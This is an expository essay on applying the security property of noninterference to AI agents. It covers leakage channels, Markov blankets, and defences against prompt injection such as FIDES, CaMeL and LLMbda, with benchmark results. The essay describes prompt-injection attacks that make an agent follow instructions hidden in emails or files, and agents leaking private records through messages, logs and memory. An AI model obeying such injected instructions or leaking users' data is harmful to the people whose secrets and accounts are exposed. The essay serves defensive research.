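# Obstacles to transferring noninterference from programs to open-world AI agents

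## Noninterference and what it takes for granted

Noninterference is a definition of secrecy from computer security. A system satisfies it when changing the secret inputs changes nothing that an observer without clearance can see. The definition comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It became the main standard in the study of information flow, which is where data goes inside a system once something has read it.

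Access control, the more familiar safeguard, does not answer that question. A file permission determines which programs may open Ana's calendar, but not what they do with the contents. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access is safe to grant only to programs that never leak, and permissions cannot identify those programs. Information-flow control addresses this problem by enforcing rules on where data may go during processing. Noninterference is the usual statement of what those rules should achieve.

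### The definition

Goguen and Meseguer define noninterference on an abstract machine with users, states, commands and outputs. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if, after any sequence of commands, everyone in the second group sees exactly what they would have seen if the first group's commands were removed from the sequence. For example, the first group may be able to create, edit and delete a file that did not exist at the start. Under noninterference, a user in the second group who looks for the file will never find it, even after the first group creates it.

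A slightly different form is easier to work with. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, described a machine with two input channels and two output channels. One pair is high: it carries data that the system must keep from some observer. The other pair is low: it carries what that observer may see. At each step the machine takes one high input and one low input, and it produces one high output and one low output. Write *i* for a whole sequence of inputs, *q*(*i*) for the outputs that the machine *q* produces in response, and low(·) for what remains of a sequence after deleting its high half. The machine has noninterference if, for all input sequences *i*₁ and *i*₂,

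low(*i*₁) = low(*i*₂) implies low(*q*(*i*₁)) = low(*q*(*i*₂)).

If two input sequences are the same once the high inputs are removed, their low outputs are the same too. This is nearly equivalent to the 1982 version, because if removing the high inputs from a run never changes what the low observer sees, then any two runs that differ only in their high inputs must look the same to that observer.

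Suppose a machine receives a high number and a low number at each step. In one run the pairs are (7, 1) and (4, 2), and in another they are (0, 1) and (9, 2). The low inputs are 1 and 2 both times, so noninterference requires the low outputs to match. A machine that prints the running total of the low numbers on its low channel prints 1, 3 in both runs and passes. A machine that prints the running total of all the numbers there prints 8, 14 in one run and 1, 12 in the other, so it fails. The high output may depend on any input, since whoever reads it has clearance. For machines that make random choices, Tschantz and colleagues compared the probabilities of the low outputs instead of the outputs themselves.

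### Labels and trust

Two levels are enough to state the definition, but most organisations need more. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives every piece of data a security class, now usually called a label, which records who may read the data. Data with one label may flow to certain other labels, and Denning showed that under mild conditions the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label above both, called their join. Anything computed from two pieces of data takes the join of their labels. Low and high form the smallest useful lattice, in which combining low and high data gives high data. In a richer example of Denning's, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a document that mixes medical and financial information may go only to places cleared for both.

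Recent work on AI combines labels in the same way. In the lattice used for the experiments in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a label is the set of people who may read a document. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. The join rule is conservative, since it marks a program's output as secret even if the program opens a secret file, ignores it and so reveals nothing.

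Labels can also record how far to trust data, which gives an integrity version of noninterference. Untrusted data replaces the secret and trusted actions replace the low output, so changing what an untrusted source has written must not change what the system does on its owner's authority. Sabelfeld and Myers traced the idea to the security researcher Kenneth Biba and noted that the parallel with secrecy is incomplete. A program can ruin good data by miscalculating, with no outsider involved, so full integrity would require proving the program correct. For AI systems, the pressing case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the system obeys them. Some recent defences, including the FIDES planner of *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), track both secrecy and trust.

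### Ana's appointment

Ana has a hospital appointment on one weekday next week, and she does not want her employer to know which day. The rest of her week is empty. The employer asks her AI assistant for her first free day. The assistant checks the calendar and answers Monday, or Tuesday if the appointment is on Monday.

This answer is true, tells the employer what they need to know, and doesn't mention the hospital, but it violates noninterference. The day of the appointment is the high input, the employer's question is the low input, and the reply is the low output. The same question gets the reply "Tuesday" if the appointment is on Monday and "Monday" if it is on Wednesday. Because the reply varies with the secret, it violates noninterference regardless of what the employer already knows. An employer who knows that Ana has one appointment that week would learn from "Tuesday" that it is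 on Monday, and from "Monday" that it is later in the week.

A cleverer assistant would have the same problem. Noninterference requires its reply to be the same for all five possible appointments. If that reply is "Wednesday", it is wrong in the week when Ana is at the hospital on Wednesday, and the same goes for every other day. Choosing at random does not help, because the odds of each reply would have to be the same whatever the secret is, so any day the assistant might name would sometimes be the day of the appointment. This holds even if the employer asks for any free day instead of the first one. An assistant that must satisfy noninterference and never be wrong can only decline to name a day. Noninterference therefore conflicts with the task itself, because arranging a meeting means passing on facts about a calendar.

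### Four assumptions

Ana's assistant was easy to judge because the example is small and closed. The verdict depended on four assumptions: someone has listed the inputs and outputs, every piece of data has a fixed label, nothing outside the model carries information, and whoever checks the system knows the program.

Noninterference takes for granted that it is settled what counts as an input and what counts as an output. The list of inputs and outputs need not be short or even finite, and Goguen and Meseguer thought the approach would work just as well for an office run entirely by hand. But their definition covers every possible sequence of commands, which means something only once the commands and outputs have been specified. The list must also include every secret that enters the system. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes on the 1982 paper, identifies two unstated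 assumptions in the model: the machine holds nothing sensitive when it starts, and information enters only through commands. If Ana's appointment was already in the calendar when the machine started, there is no secret command to remove, so the runs with and without secrets are identical and the leaky assistant passes. The example works only because it treats the day of the appointment as an input.

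Labels were not entirely fixed in the original theory. Denning allowed for labels that change with the contents of a file, and Goguen and Meseguer did not require a user's security level to stay constant. One of their examples is a command that permanently drops the user who issues it to the lowest level. They handled such cases with conditional assertions, in which one group must not interfere with another as long as some condition on the past commands holds. These assertions can also describe deliberate releases of secret data. Still, someone must write the condition beforehand, in terms of events that the machine records. Goguen and Meseguer set out four stages: find out what a community needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. Only the last, they wrote, is purely mathematical. In Ana's case, someone has already decided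 that the appointment is high for her employer, and the definition provides no basis for that decision. An assistant that hid the appointment from the hospital would satisfy the definition equally well.

Goguen and Meseguer explicitly assumed that nothing outside the model carries information. They treated all the information the system gives its users as passing through the output function, and noted that users can presumably learn things in other ways, which they did not try to describe. Denning excluded covert channels, such as the load one program puts on a shared machine. Sabelfeld and Myers gave the example of smart cards, which draw their power from the terminal that reads them, so a hostile terminal can measure how much they use. A program may be secure on an abstract computer that needs no electricity and still leak on a real card. Sabelfeld and Myers concluded that a system protects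 secrets only relative to a model of what an attacker can observe. In Ana's case, the model contains one question and one reply. It leaves out how long the assistant took to answer and the colleague who sees her in the hospital car park.

Security researchers had the least reason to notice the assumption that whoever checks a system knows its program. Tschantz and colleagues attributed this to the field's history, since much of the work grew out of the demand for secure military computers, where the people checking the system also helped build it. Ana's advisers had the program, so they could work through all five cases in a minute. Tschantz and colleagues were interested in people without that access, such as outside researchers trying to find out whether Google uses a visitor's personal data to choose advertisements. These researchers can supply some of the inputs and see some of the outputs,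 but they cannot inspect the program or return the system to its starting state to try again with a different secret.

Tschantz and colleagues proved that an outsider in this position has no reliable method for detecting interference. Suppose a method reports interference after some exchange with the system. A second system that always produces those same outputs, whatever anyone types, would lead the method to give the same report, yet that system has no interference. A similar argument applies to any method that reports noninterference, provided there are at least two possible secrets and two possible visible outputs. Outsiders can still gather statistical evidence from many trials, as Tschantz and colleagues later did to study Google's advertisements.

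### Agents and boundaries

Ana's assistant belongs to a class of systems that now test all four assumptions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools for taking actions at its own discretion. When the model is a large language model, the system is called an LLM agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how such an agent works as a loop that builds up a conversation. The conversation starts with the user's instruction. The model then produces a response, which may be a request to use a tool. If it is, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model produces its next response from everything so far. The loop ends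 with a message to the user. In Ana's case, the employer's email goes in, the model requests the calendar, the program fetches it, and the model writes a reply based on a single text that contains both the question and the secret.

The definition can still apply to such agents. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for writing LLM agents and gave a machine-checked proof of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the theorem concerns the probabilities of outputs. It does not cover what an observer could learn from a program's failure to finish. The proof treats the model's responses as random draws that depend only on the conversation, so it does not require knowing how the model works internally. Outside the model, as in the older theory, each value carries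 a label and each step of the program follows a known rule.

Noninterference is harder to apply to an open-world agent, because nobody has listed in advance its inputs, its effects or the parties it deals with. NIST asked in its notice for advice on agents that deal with web services, machinery, other agents and people who are not their users, and asked whether such agents already run widely on the open internet.

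Some AI safety researchers want a formal condition of this kind for more than preventing leaks. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) proposes boundaries as a concept missing from utility theory, which describes agents by their preferences. A boundary is whatever separates the inside of a person or other living system from its surroundings, including the channels through which it perceives and acts. An AI that has to satisfy people's preferences must first infer them, and a capable one might find it easier to change them. A rule about what may cross a boundary might be easier to state and check. It would keep a person's private things private and leave their decisions to them. Critch has proposed measures for the flow across the boundary in each direction.

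Noninterference is an obvious candidate because its confidentiality and integrity readings closely resemble these two parts, but taken literally it is too strict for both. Ana wants her employer to get an answer about next week, and she goes to the hospital partly so that a doctor can change her mind.

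## Locating an agent's inputs and outputs

Noninterference requires a complete list of inputs and outputs, which was given in Ana's example. An ordinary program's design provides most of this list. An agent that is part of the world it acts on has no such design, and it is unclear whether a complete list exists.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, and her choices are facts about it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded, and the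 first property they list is that such agents lack well-defined input and output channels.

One of their reasons is that a world much larger than Emmy may contain a second robot that runs the same code and has had the same experiences, so that whatever Emmy decides, the other robot decides too. An observer can count one robot or both as "Emmy", and this choice determines whether the second robot's movements are among her outputs. This situation is ordinary for software, since companies run many copies of one model at once.

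AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, is a formal counterpart to Alexei. At each step AIXI sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. The machine that Tschantz and colleagues used to define noninterference is also separate from its surroundings, and everything that enters or leaves it passes through named inputs and outputs.

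In later theory, the agent must also predict its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that does this and proved that it fails in several of the ways critics had expected. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a new class of models meant to avoid these failures. In both cases the agent predicts an exchange between itself and its environment, so the theory still assumes a division between the two.

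*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Emmy by building the agent out of the same material as its environment. One of its example environments is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of this grid, with some cells for its internal state, some for input and some for output. Working out the internal cells one step ahead requires knowing the ring of cells around them, and each further step requires a ring one cell deeper. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that the agent has a proper interface, receiving observations and returning actions, if its input cells are exactly the ring for some number of steps.

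A given patch may not meet this condition. If a cell in the ring is missing from the input list, a disturbance there can change the agent's memory without counting as an observation. Neighbours in this grid also affect each other, so every cell touching the interior responds to it, whether or not that cell is labelled an output.

### What goes in and out of an LLM agent

An LLM agent is superficially more like Alexei, because the model reads a single text, its context window, and writes more text. But the text in the window comes from many sources, and the model's output goes to many places.

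Suppose the employer asks for a free day again, and the assistant now runs on Ana's work laptop. The reply to the employer is only one of the places where her appointment might show. The assistant sends the calendar service a search for next week's events, and the result includes the whole entry, with the name of the clinic. The surrounding program logs the search and the result. The assistant saves a note about Ana's week for future use and drafts an agenda in a folder that her team shares. Some of the other programs on the laptop can read its files or measure how busy it is.

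In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) sorted these places into seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs, and artifacts such as generated files. One case that prompted their work resembles Ana's. In a healthcare system they audited, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

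El Yagoubi and colleagues then built 1,000 scenarios, each with a set of private fields and a smaller set that the task required. They counted a run as leaking if a private field outside the smaller set appeared in a channel. They measured three of the seven channels across 4,979 runs with older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In systems with several agents, such fields appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. At least one channel leaked in 68.9% of runs, so in about 42% of runs the leak was inside the system but not in the final output. Single agents leaked more often in their final outputs, at 43.2%. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that only final outputs allow a fair comparison between the two designs, because a single agent has no other agents to message. The rates may not hold for current models, but an audit that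 reads only final outputs would miss internal leaks with any model.

Memory complicates the list in another way, because the same file is an output of one session and an input to the next. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, starts every conversation by loading instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes for itself. A note about Ana's hospital visit would then be loaded into every later conversation, including one only about her employer. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) compares leakage through memory, retrieved documents and tools, and finds memory the worst by a wide margin.

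It is also unclear when the list is complete. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) adopts the same seven channels and calls them "complete for our threat model", but that claim covers only a chosen set of attackers. El Yagoubi and colleagues excluded anyone with administrative access to the infrastructure, which on a work laptop includes the employer's IT department.

Some entries on the list are also very broad. According to *Formal Skill* (2026), coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI give the model a shell, which lets it send commands to the operating system. An inventory would record the shell as a single tool with arguments and results, but those arguments can be nearly any command the machine accepts.

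### A list that changes during the run

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, notes that each new capability, whether tools, memory, planning or work with other agents, adds places where data is read, written or sent. Agents can now gain such capabilities while they run. Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets a server add, change or disable a tool mid-session and notify the agent that its list of tools has changed. In an example from the documentation, a tool's description changes to "Run the weekly report and email it". If the earlier version did not send email, the agent now has a new output, even though the tool's name is the same.

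An installed tool may also see more than the agent sends it. *MalTool* (2026) notes that a tool normally can't read the conversation unless the agent passes it along, but does inherit the agent's access to files, stored memory and passwords. A tool that receives only the words "next week" could still open Ana's calendar file. Agents may also load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, on demand. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) concludes that nobody can fully verify skills before the agent uses them. Some agents also write their own tools. *CacheRouter* (2026) describes an agent that, when no existing tool will do, writes one, tests it and stores it for reuse. Ana's assistant might write a script that publishes her free days on a booking page, creating an output that did not exist when anyone checked the system.

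One engineering answer is to list the operations beneath the tools instead of the tools themselves. *Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a system for running agents in which an agent may load skills and write tools, but neither gives it new authority over files, the network or other resources. Code that the agent writes can reach those resources only through a single system call, which goes through the same checks as the built-in tools. The set of tools can then grow while the set of underlying operations stays fixed. Similarly, the LLMbda calculus can cover agents that write their own code because the new code has to obey the same rules as the old.

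This restores a finite list, but the operations on it are coarse. For example, "write to this file" does not specify who will later read the file. The list is also only as reliable as the layer that enforces it, and *Agent libOS* lets the host load modules that add new system calls and that everyone must then trust.

### Markov blankets

A sandbox has an edge because somebody built one. Ana has no sandbox, and a rule that an AI should respect her boundary, of the kind Critch proposed, needs another way of finding where she ends. The best-known candidate is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of random variables. A set of variables *B* is a Markov blanket for a set *Z* if, for anyone who knows the values in *B*, the variables in *Z* and all the remaining variables *S* carry no further information about each other:

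*p*(*s*, *z* | *b*) = *p*(*s* | *b*) *p*(*z* | *b*).

In a network whose arrows run from causes to effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In the simplest version of Ana's case, the calendar entry affects the reply only through the text in the context window. Someone who has read that text learns nothing more about the reply by looking at the calendar, so the text is a blanket between the two.

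The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used blankets to describe organisms. They divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the world. If every agent had such a blanket, the inputs and outputs that noninterference needs would be facts about the agent, and analysts would not have to choose them.

Sam Eisenstat raised an objection to using Markov blankets to locate agents, which Demski published in 2023. In a causal network with a variable for each place at each moment, a blanket is a fixed set of variables. It can surround an agent that sits still or moves along a predictable path. But suppose Ana turns left or right depending on a phone call. The variable for the left-hand pavement a minute later describes part of Ana in some outcomes and empty air in others, so no fixed set of variables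 contains all of Ana and nothing else. Learning which way she went does not help, because a blanket is defined by the probabilities before anyone learns the outcome. For someone who knows every value, all the variables are trivially independent and any set would qualify. The modeller could instead use one variable for Ana at each moment, wherever she is, but that requires locating Ana before drawing the blanket.

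The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that this works only against blankets that are cuts through the network. A blanket can be any random variable that makes two parts of the world independent, including a complicated function of the physical variables, such as "the temperature of Ana's skin, wherever her skin is". Wentworth also offered a counterargument to his own reply, that knowing which functions to use seems to require already knowing where the agent is. Demski disagreed with this counterargument, since someone can know that skin temperature, the light on the skin and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

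Demski then withdrew part of the argument, adding a note that it had needlessly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly with a causal model. Without that fit, it is still difficult to distinguish inputs from outputs, as noninterference requires. Those terms are causal, but a blanket is defined by independence, which has no direction. If the blanket variables have no place in a causal network, the definition does not show which of them carry influence inward and which carry it outward.

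Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present a later algorithm that can follow a moving agent. It labels each small element of a system as interior, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time. It correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell and of a burning fuse, where the flame travels and its material keeps changing. They write that a blanket merely indicates one possible way of dividing the system in two, and their method favours the division with the simplest dynamics. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) objects that the statistically natural boundary need not be the one that serves a purpose. This is also true for privacy, since an algorithm that found Ana's skin would leave out her medical file, which is in a hospital database across town.

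Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, doubt that blankets are features of the world. Pearl's blankets belong to a model, and they argue that Friston's use of them as physical boundaries needs assumptions beyond the mathematics. In a network of twenty variables, they label one variable "internal" and obtain a blanket of six others. Labelling its neighbour internal instead gives a different blanket. The blanket therefore can't be used to find out which variables are internal, because someone has to choose those before identifying it.

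They make a similar point about Friston's simulation of a primordial soup, in which a membrane-like layer seems to form around a core of particles. The particles affect each other through both electrochemical and Newtonian forces, but Friston computed the blanket from a network that included only the electrochemical ones, and he gave no reason for leaving out the others. Ignoring a program's running time in a security proof is the same kind of choice.

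### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used interventions instead of independence to look for agents. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the odds reverse and the mouse goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't meet the definition, because it would not move if the pipe became wider.

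Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure by pairing every variable with a mechanism that records how the variable depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and notes which mechanisms respond. A variable is a decision if its mechanism adapts to changes elsewhere but stops adapting when the experimenter cuts off the variable's own effects. The procedure also finds what the decision is for and which variables inform it. This looks promising for noninterference because it would locate an agent's actions, and the information they are based on, by experiment.

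The proof that the procedure works assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. An experimenter could have that much control over a simulated mouse, but not over Ana. The results also depend on whether the experimenter counts the process that produced a system as part of it. A thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt when someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction between a trained policy, which is usually frozen, and the training process that produced it. LLM agents do not fit neatly into either category, since the model's weights are frozen but it will often change its tool calls when it learns from a message that a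 tool now works differently.

The experimenter must also choose the variables without help from the procedure. If a model leaves out the assistant's choice of reply but includes the resulting email, the procedure labels the email as the decision. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on the frame, meaning the set of variables in the model.

The number of agents in a causal model, and their goals, can depend on the model's level of detail. In an actor-critic learning system, the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, neither of which aims at the reward, while a coarser model contains one agent that does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as one agent if a simpler causal model,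 with the group as a single rational decision-maker, faithfully captures the detailed one. The actor and critic together meet this criterion, so the coarser model is legitimate. Any variable is an agent with respect to a goal that is always equally satisfied, so the paper reserves the term "non-trivial" for agents whose behaviour changes with circumstances.

If the hospital's scheduling and verification agents count as one agent, the message forwarding the patient's record is internal and not an output. If they count as two, it is an output of the scheduling agent and an input to the verification agent. Even a perfect case for treating them as one would not make the message safe, because the criterion concerns how well a model predicts behaviour, and someone who reads the logs can still read the record.

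Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extended the point from decisions to agency as a whole. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on prior commitments, beginning with its boundary, and they call these commitments arbitrary. In one of their examples, from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for security, where a boundary that leaves out the channel the employer is reading is plainly worse than one that includes it.

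### Noninterference relative to a chosen edge

If the modeller chooses the system's boundary, a noninterference claim holds only relative to that choice, and moving the boundary can change the verdict even when the proof is sound. Suppose Ana's assistant always answers "please ask Ana" but writes the day of her appointment in a log that her employer can read. The assistant satisfies noninterference if the reply is the only low output, but not if the log is also a low output. Widening the boundary can also hide a leak. If the modeller treats the employer's inbox as part of the system, the leaky reply from the original example never leaves the system.

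Listing too many channels is safer, however, than listing too few. Adding an output that the observer can see, or a secret that might enter, can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. A cautious modeller can therefore include every doubtful channel, and the resulting claim will be at least as strong as before. But as the list grows, fewer useful systems pass, as in the earlier example of Ana's assistant.

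This kind of caution works best when the list of inputs and outputs does not change. A smart card cannot gain a new antenna after its evaluation, but an agent that installs tools and writes scripts can add outputs that no one considered. Evaluators need to either recheck a claim about such an agent whenever the list changes or draw the system's boundary at a layer that the agent cannot alter.

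## Assigning and tracking labels in language-model agents

Applying noninterference to an agent requires a complete list of its inputs and outputs, a label for each input, and a way to track that label through whatever the agent does with the data. Tracking labels is mostly an engineering problem, and researchers have made good progress on it. Choosing them is harder, because whether a fact should be labeled high or low depends on who is asking and why.

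### One context, one label

An ordinary program keeps its data in separate variables. If one line adds two public numbers and another reads a secret, an analyst can show that the sum does not depend on the secret. A language model reads a single text, and any word in it may affect any word of the response. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating these flows of information as an open research problem. Without a solution, the safe rule is to apply Denning's join to the whole context, which gives the response the combined restrictions of everything the model has read.

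Restricting everything a model writes according to everything it has read soon gets in the way. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to deal with the morning's email, and it starts by opening her calendar, which only she may read. From then on, only Ana may read anything the model writes, including a note to a supplier about a broken printer. Integrity labels have a similar problem, because after the model reads one email from a stranger, all its later actions count as untrusted. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) proved in *APPA* that further reading never lifts such a restriction, since each new item can only remove readers from the label or lower its level of trust.

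Some researchers try to identify which inputs influenced an output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method that finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, which may allow a looser label. *GIF* (2026) works on a finer scale, estimating how much each labelled token (a word or part of a word) affected the tokens of a proposed action. Because influence can be harmless, one version uses a second language model to review the most influential passages and allow or deny the action. The final decision then depends on a model's judgement, which label rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

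### FIDES and explicit secrecy

FIDES, which a Microsoft team presented in 2025, keeps the strict rule and limits what the model reads. The program around the model labels each message with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. The user's instructions normally start as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each part's label with the conversation's current label. If adding a part would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

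In FIDES, the model can use a variable's name without seeing its contents. Suppose Ana asks the model to summarize her last three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The model requests the emails and gets back variable names. It passes these names to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for a summary. The summary goes into another variable, whose label is the join of its sources' labels. The first model then requests a message to the colleague with this variable as the text, and FIDES fills in the contents. The first model never reads the emails, so instructions hidden in them can't change who receives the summary, although they could still spoil its text.

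Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. An action with consequences, such as a bank payment, must come from trusted data, and a message may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The policy can treat the parts of a call differently, for example by requiring a trusted choice of recipient but accepting untrusted text. If a call fails the check, FIDES blocks it and notifies the model, which can try something else. The model can also read the contents of a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

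In Ana's case, her calendar would go into a variable that only she may read. The second model could work out her first free day, but its answer would have the same label, so FIDES would refuse to send it to her employer. This would protect her secret but leave the employer's question unanswered unless someone authorized a release. FIDES does allow policies with exceptions for answers that can carry little information, such as yes or no.

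FIDES does not guarantee noninterference. Its designers proved a weaker property, explicit secrecy. In their formal model, everything that tools can read or write sits in a store *d*, part of it high and part of it low. A run makes a series of tool calls, and their combined effect is a function *g* that turns one store into another. Explicit secrecy requires that if a run starting from *d*₁ has the effect *g*, then for every store *d*₂ with the same low part as *d*₁,

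low(*g*(*d*₁)) = low(*g*(*d*₂)).

Explicit secrecy requires the same calls applied to different secrets to leave the same visible results. Testing noninterference would instead mean running the agent again from *d*₂, where it might choose different calls. Explicit secrecy rules out explicit flows, in which a tool copies a secret into something the observer can see, but permits implicit flows, in which the choice of action reveals the secret. Suppose the assistant has a command that marks Ana as away, and uses it only if her appointment is on Monday. The command does the same thing whatever the calendar contains, so it satisfies explicit secrecy, but a colleague who notices the change of status learns the day.

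The FIDES paper rejects noninterference as too restrictive. It argues that ruling out implicit flows would essentially mean that once an agent had used a tool that might read a secret, it could no longer use any tool that might have a visible effect. The paper notes that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, make the same compromise.

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack) with 36 attacker goals. With the model GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with checks. Without an attack, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. With labels and checks added, it completed 37.5%, while FIDES with the same checks completed 52.5%. Across the four settings,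 FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with labels and checks. With the reasoning model o1, the difference was 16 points. Most of the tasks FIDES still failed were ones the policy was meant to block, such as the many banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

### CaMeL and LLMbda

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates the two models more sharply. According to Girrens and Wang (*SPA*, 2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything, and a quarantined model handles untrusted material but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own rules for which values it accepts. Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on people writing every rule correctly.

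CaMeL also came without a proof of noninterference. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives one for LLMbda, a small language for writing agents. In LLMbda, the conversation with the model has its own label. A program can copy the conversation, let the copy read something untrusted or secret, and then discard the copy, so the main conversation's label does not change. The copy's answer keeps its restrictive label. Programmers can therefore build the kind of isolation found in FIDES and CaMeL wherever they need it.

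Their noninterference theorem also limits how far a secret can change the odds of what an observer sees. Take two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see, and let μ and ν be the resulting probabilities of each visible outcome. If every run finishes, μ and ν are identical. Otherwise they can differ only to the extent that some runs fail to finish:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

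Here Δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and div is the probability that a run does not finish. A run that the flow rules block counts as unfinished. If 10% of runs from one starting point and 20% from the other fail to finish, Δ is at most 0.15. Unlike explicit secrecy, the theorem also covers implicit flows, because LLMbda labels the program's choices as well as its data.

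Garby and colleagues then wrote an agent in LLMbda, called Randori, and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori's model writes a plan as code and tests it on an artificial account, because errors from the real one would bring restrictive labels into the next attempt. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. The suite has 16 tasks, which Garby and colleagues ran three times each, so each figure is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 20 points or more. Randori's result is therefore statistically indistinguishable from CaMeL's with checks off. Across three models, Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

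Labels account for only part of that resistance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, fixing the plan in advance was enough because the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. Randori's completion rate also depends partly on endorsement, which lets its plans declare untrusted data trusted. Without it, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with the model Qwen3.7-plus. Both successful attacks exploited a task in which Randori had to read a file and make the payment it described, and Garby and colleagues found that removing endorsement blocked them. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot expose secrets, because marking data as trusted does not change who may read it.

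None of this covers anything outside the language. In the benchmark, the bank account and its eleven tools were written in LLMbda. A real bank, inbox or calendar would be outside it, so someone would have to correctly label all incoming data and check all sensitive outgoing data. CaMeL has a weakness at this kind of boundary. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code outside its tracked interpreter starts another attempt with clean labels, even though the new attempt depends on how the last one went. Garby and colleagues showed that secrets can escape through this loop, however carefully the interpreter tracks labels.

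### The cost in completed tasks

The table shows how many tasks each system completed with its flow checks off and on. The CaMeL figures come from reruns by Garby and colleagues, and the others from the designers of each system or test.

| System | Test | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels (GPT-4o) | AgentDojo, banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES (GPT-4o) | AgentDojo, banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
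| CaMeL (GPT-5.2) | AgentDojo, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Randori (GPT-5.2) | AgentDojo, banking | always on | 75.0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo, all settings | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| APPA (three models) | Bench-Corp | 90.0–92.5% | 88.0–90.0% |

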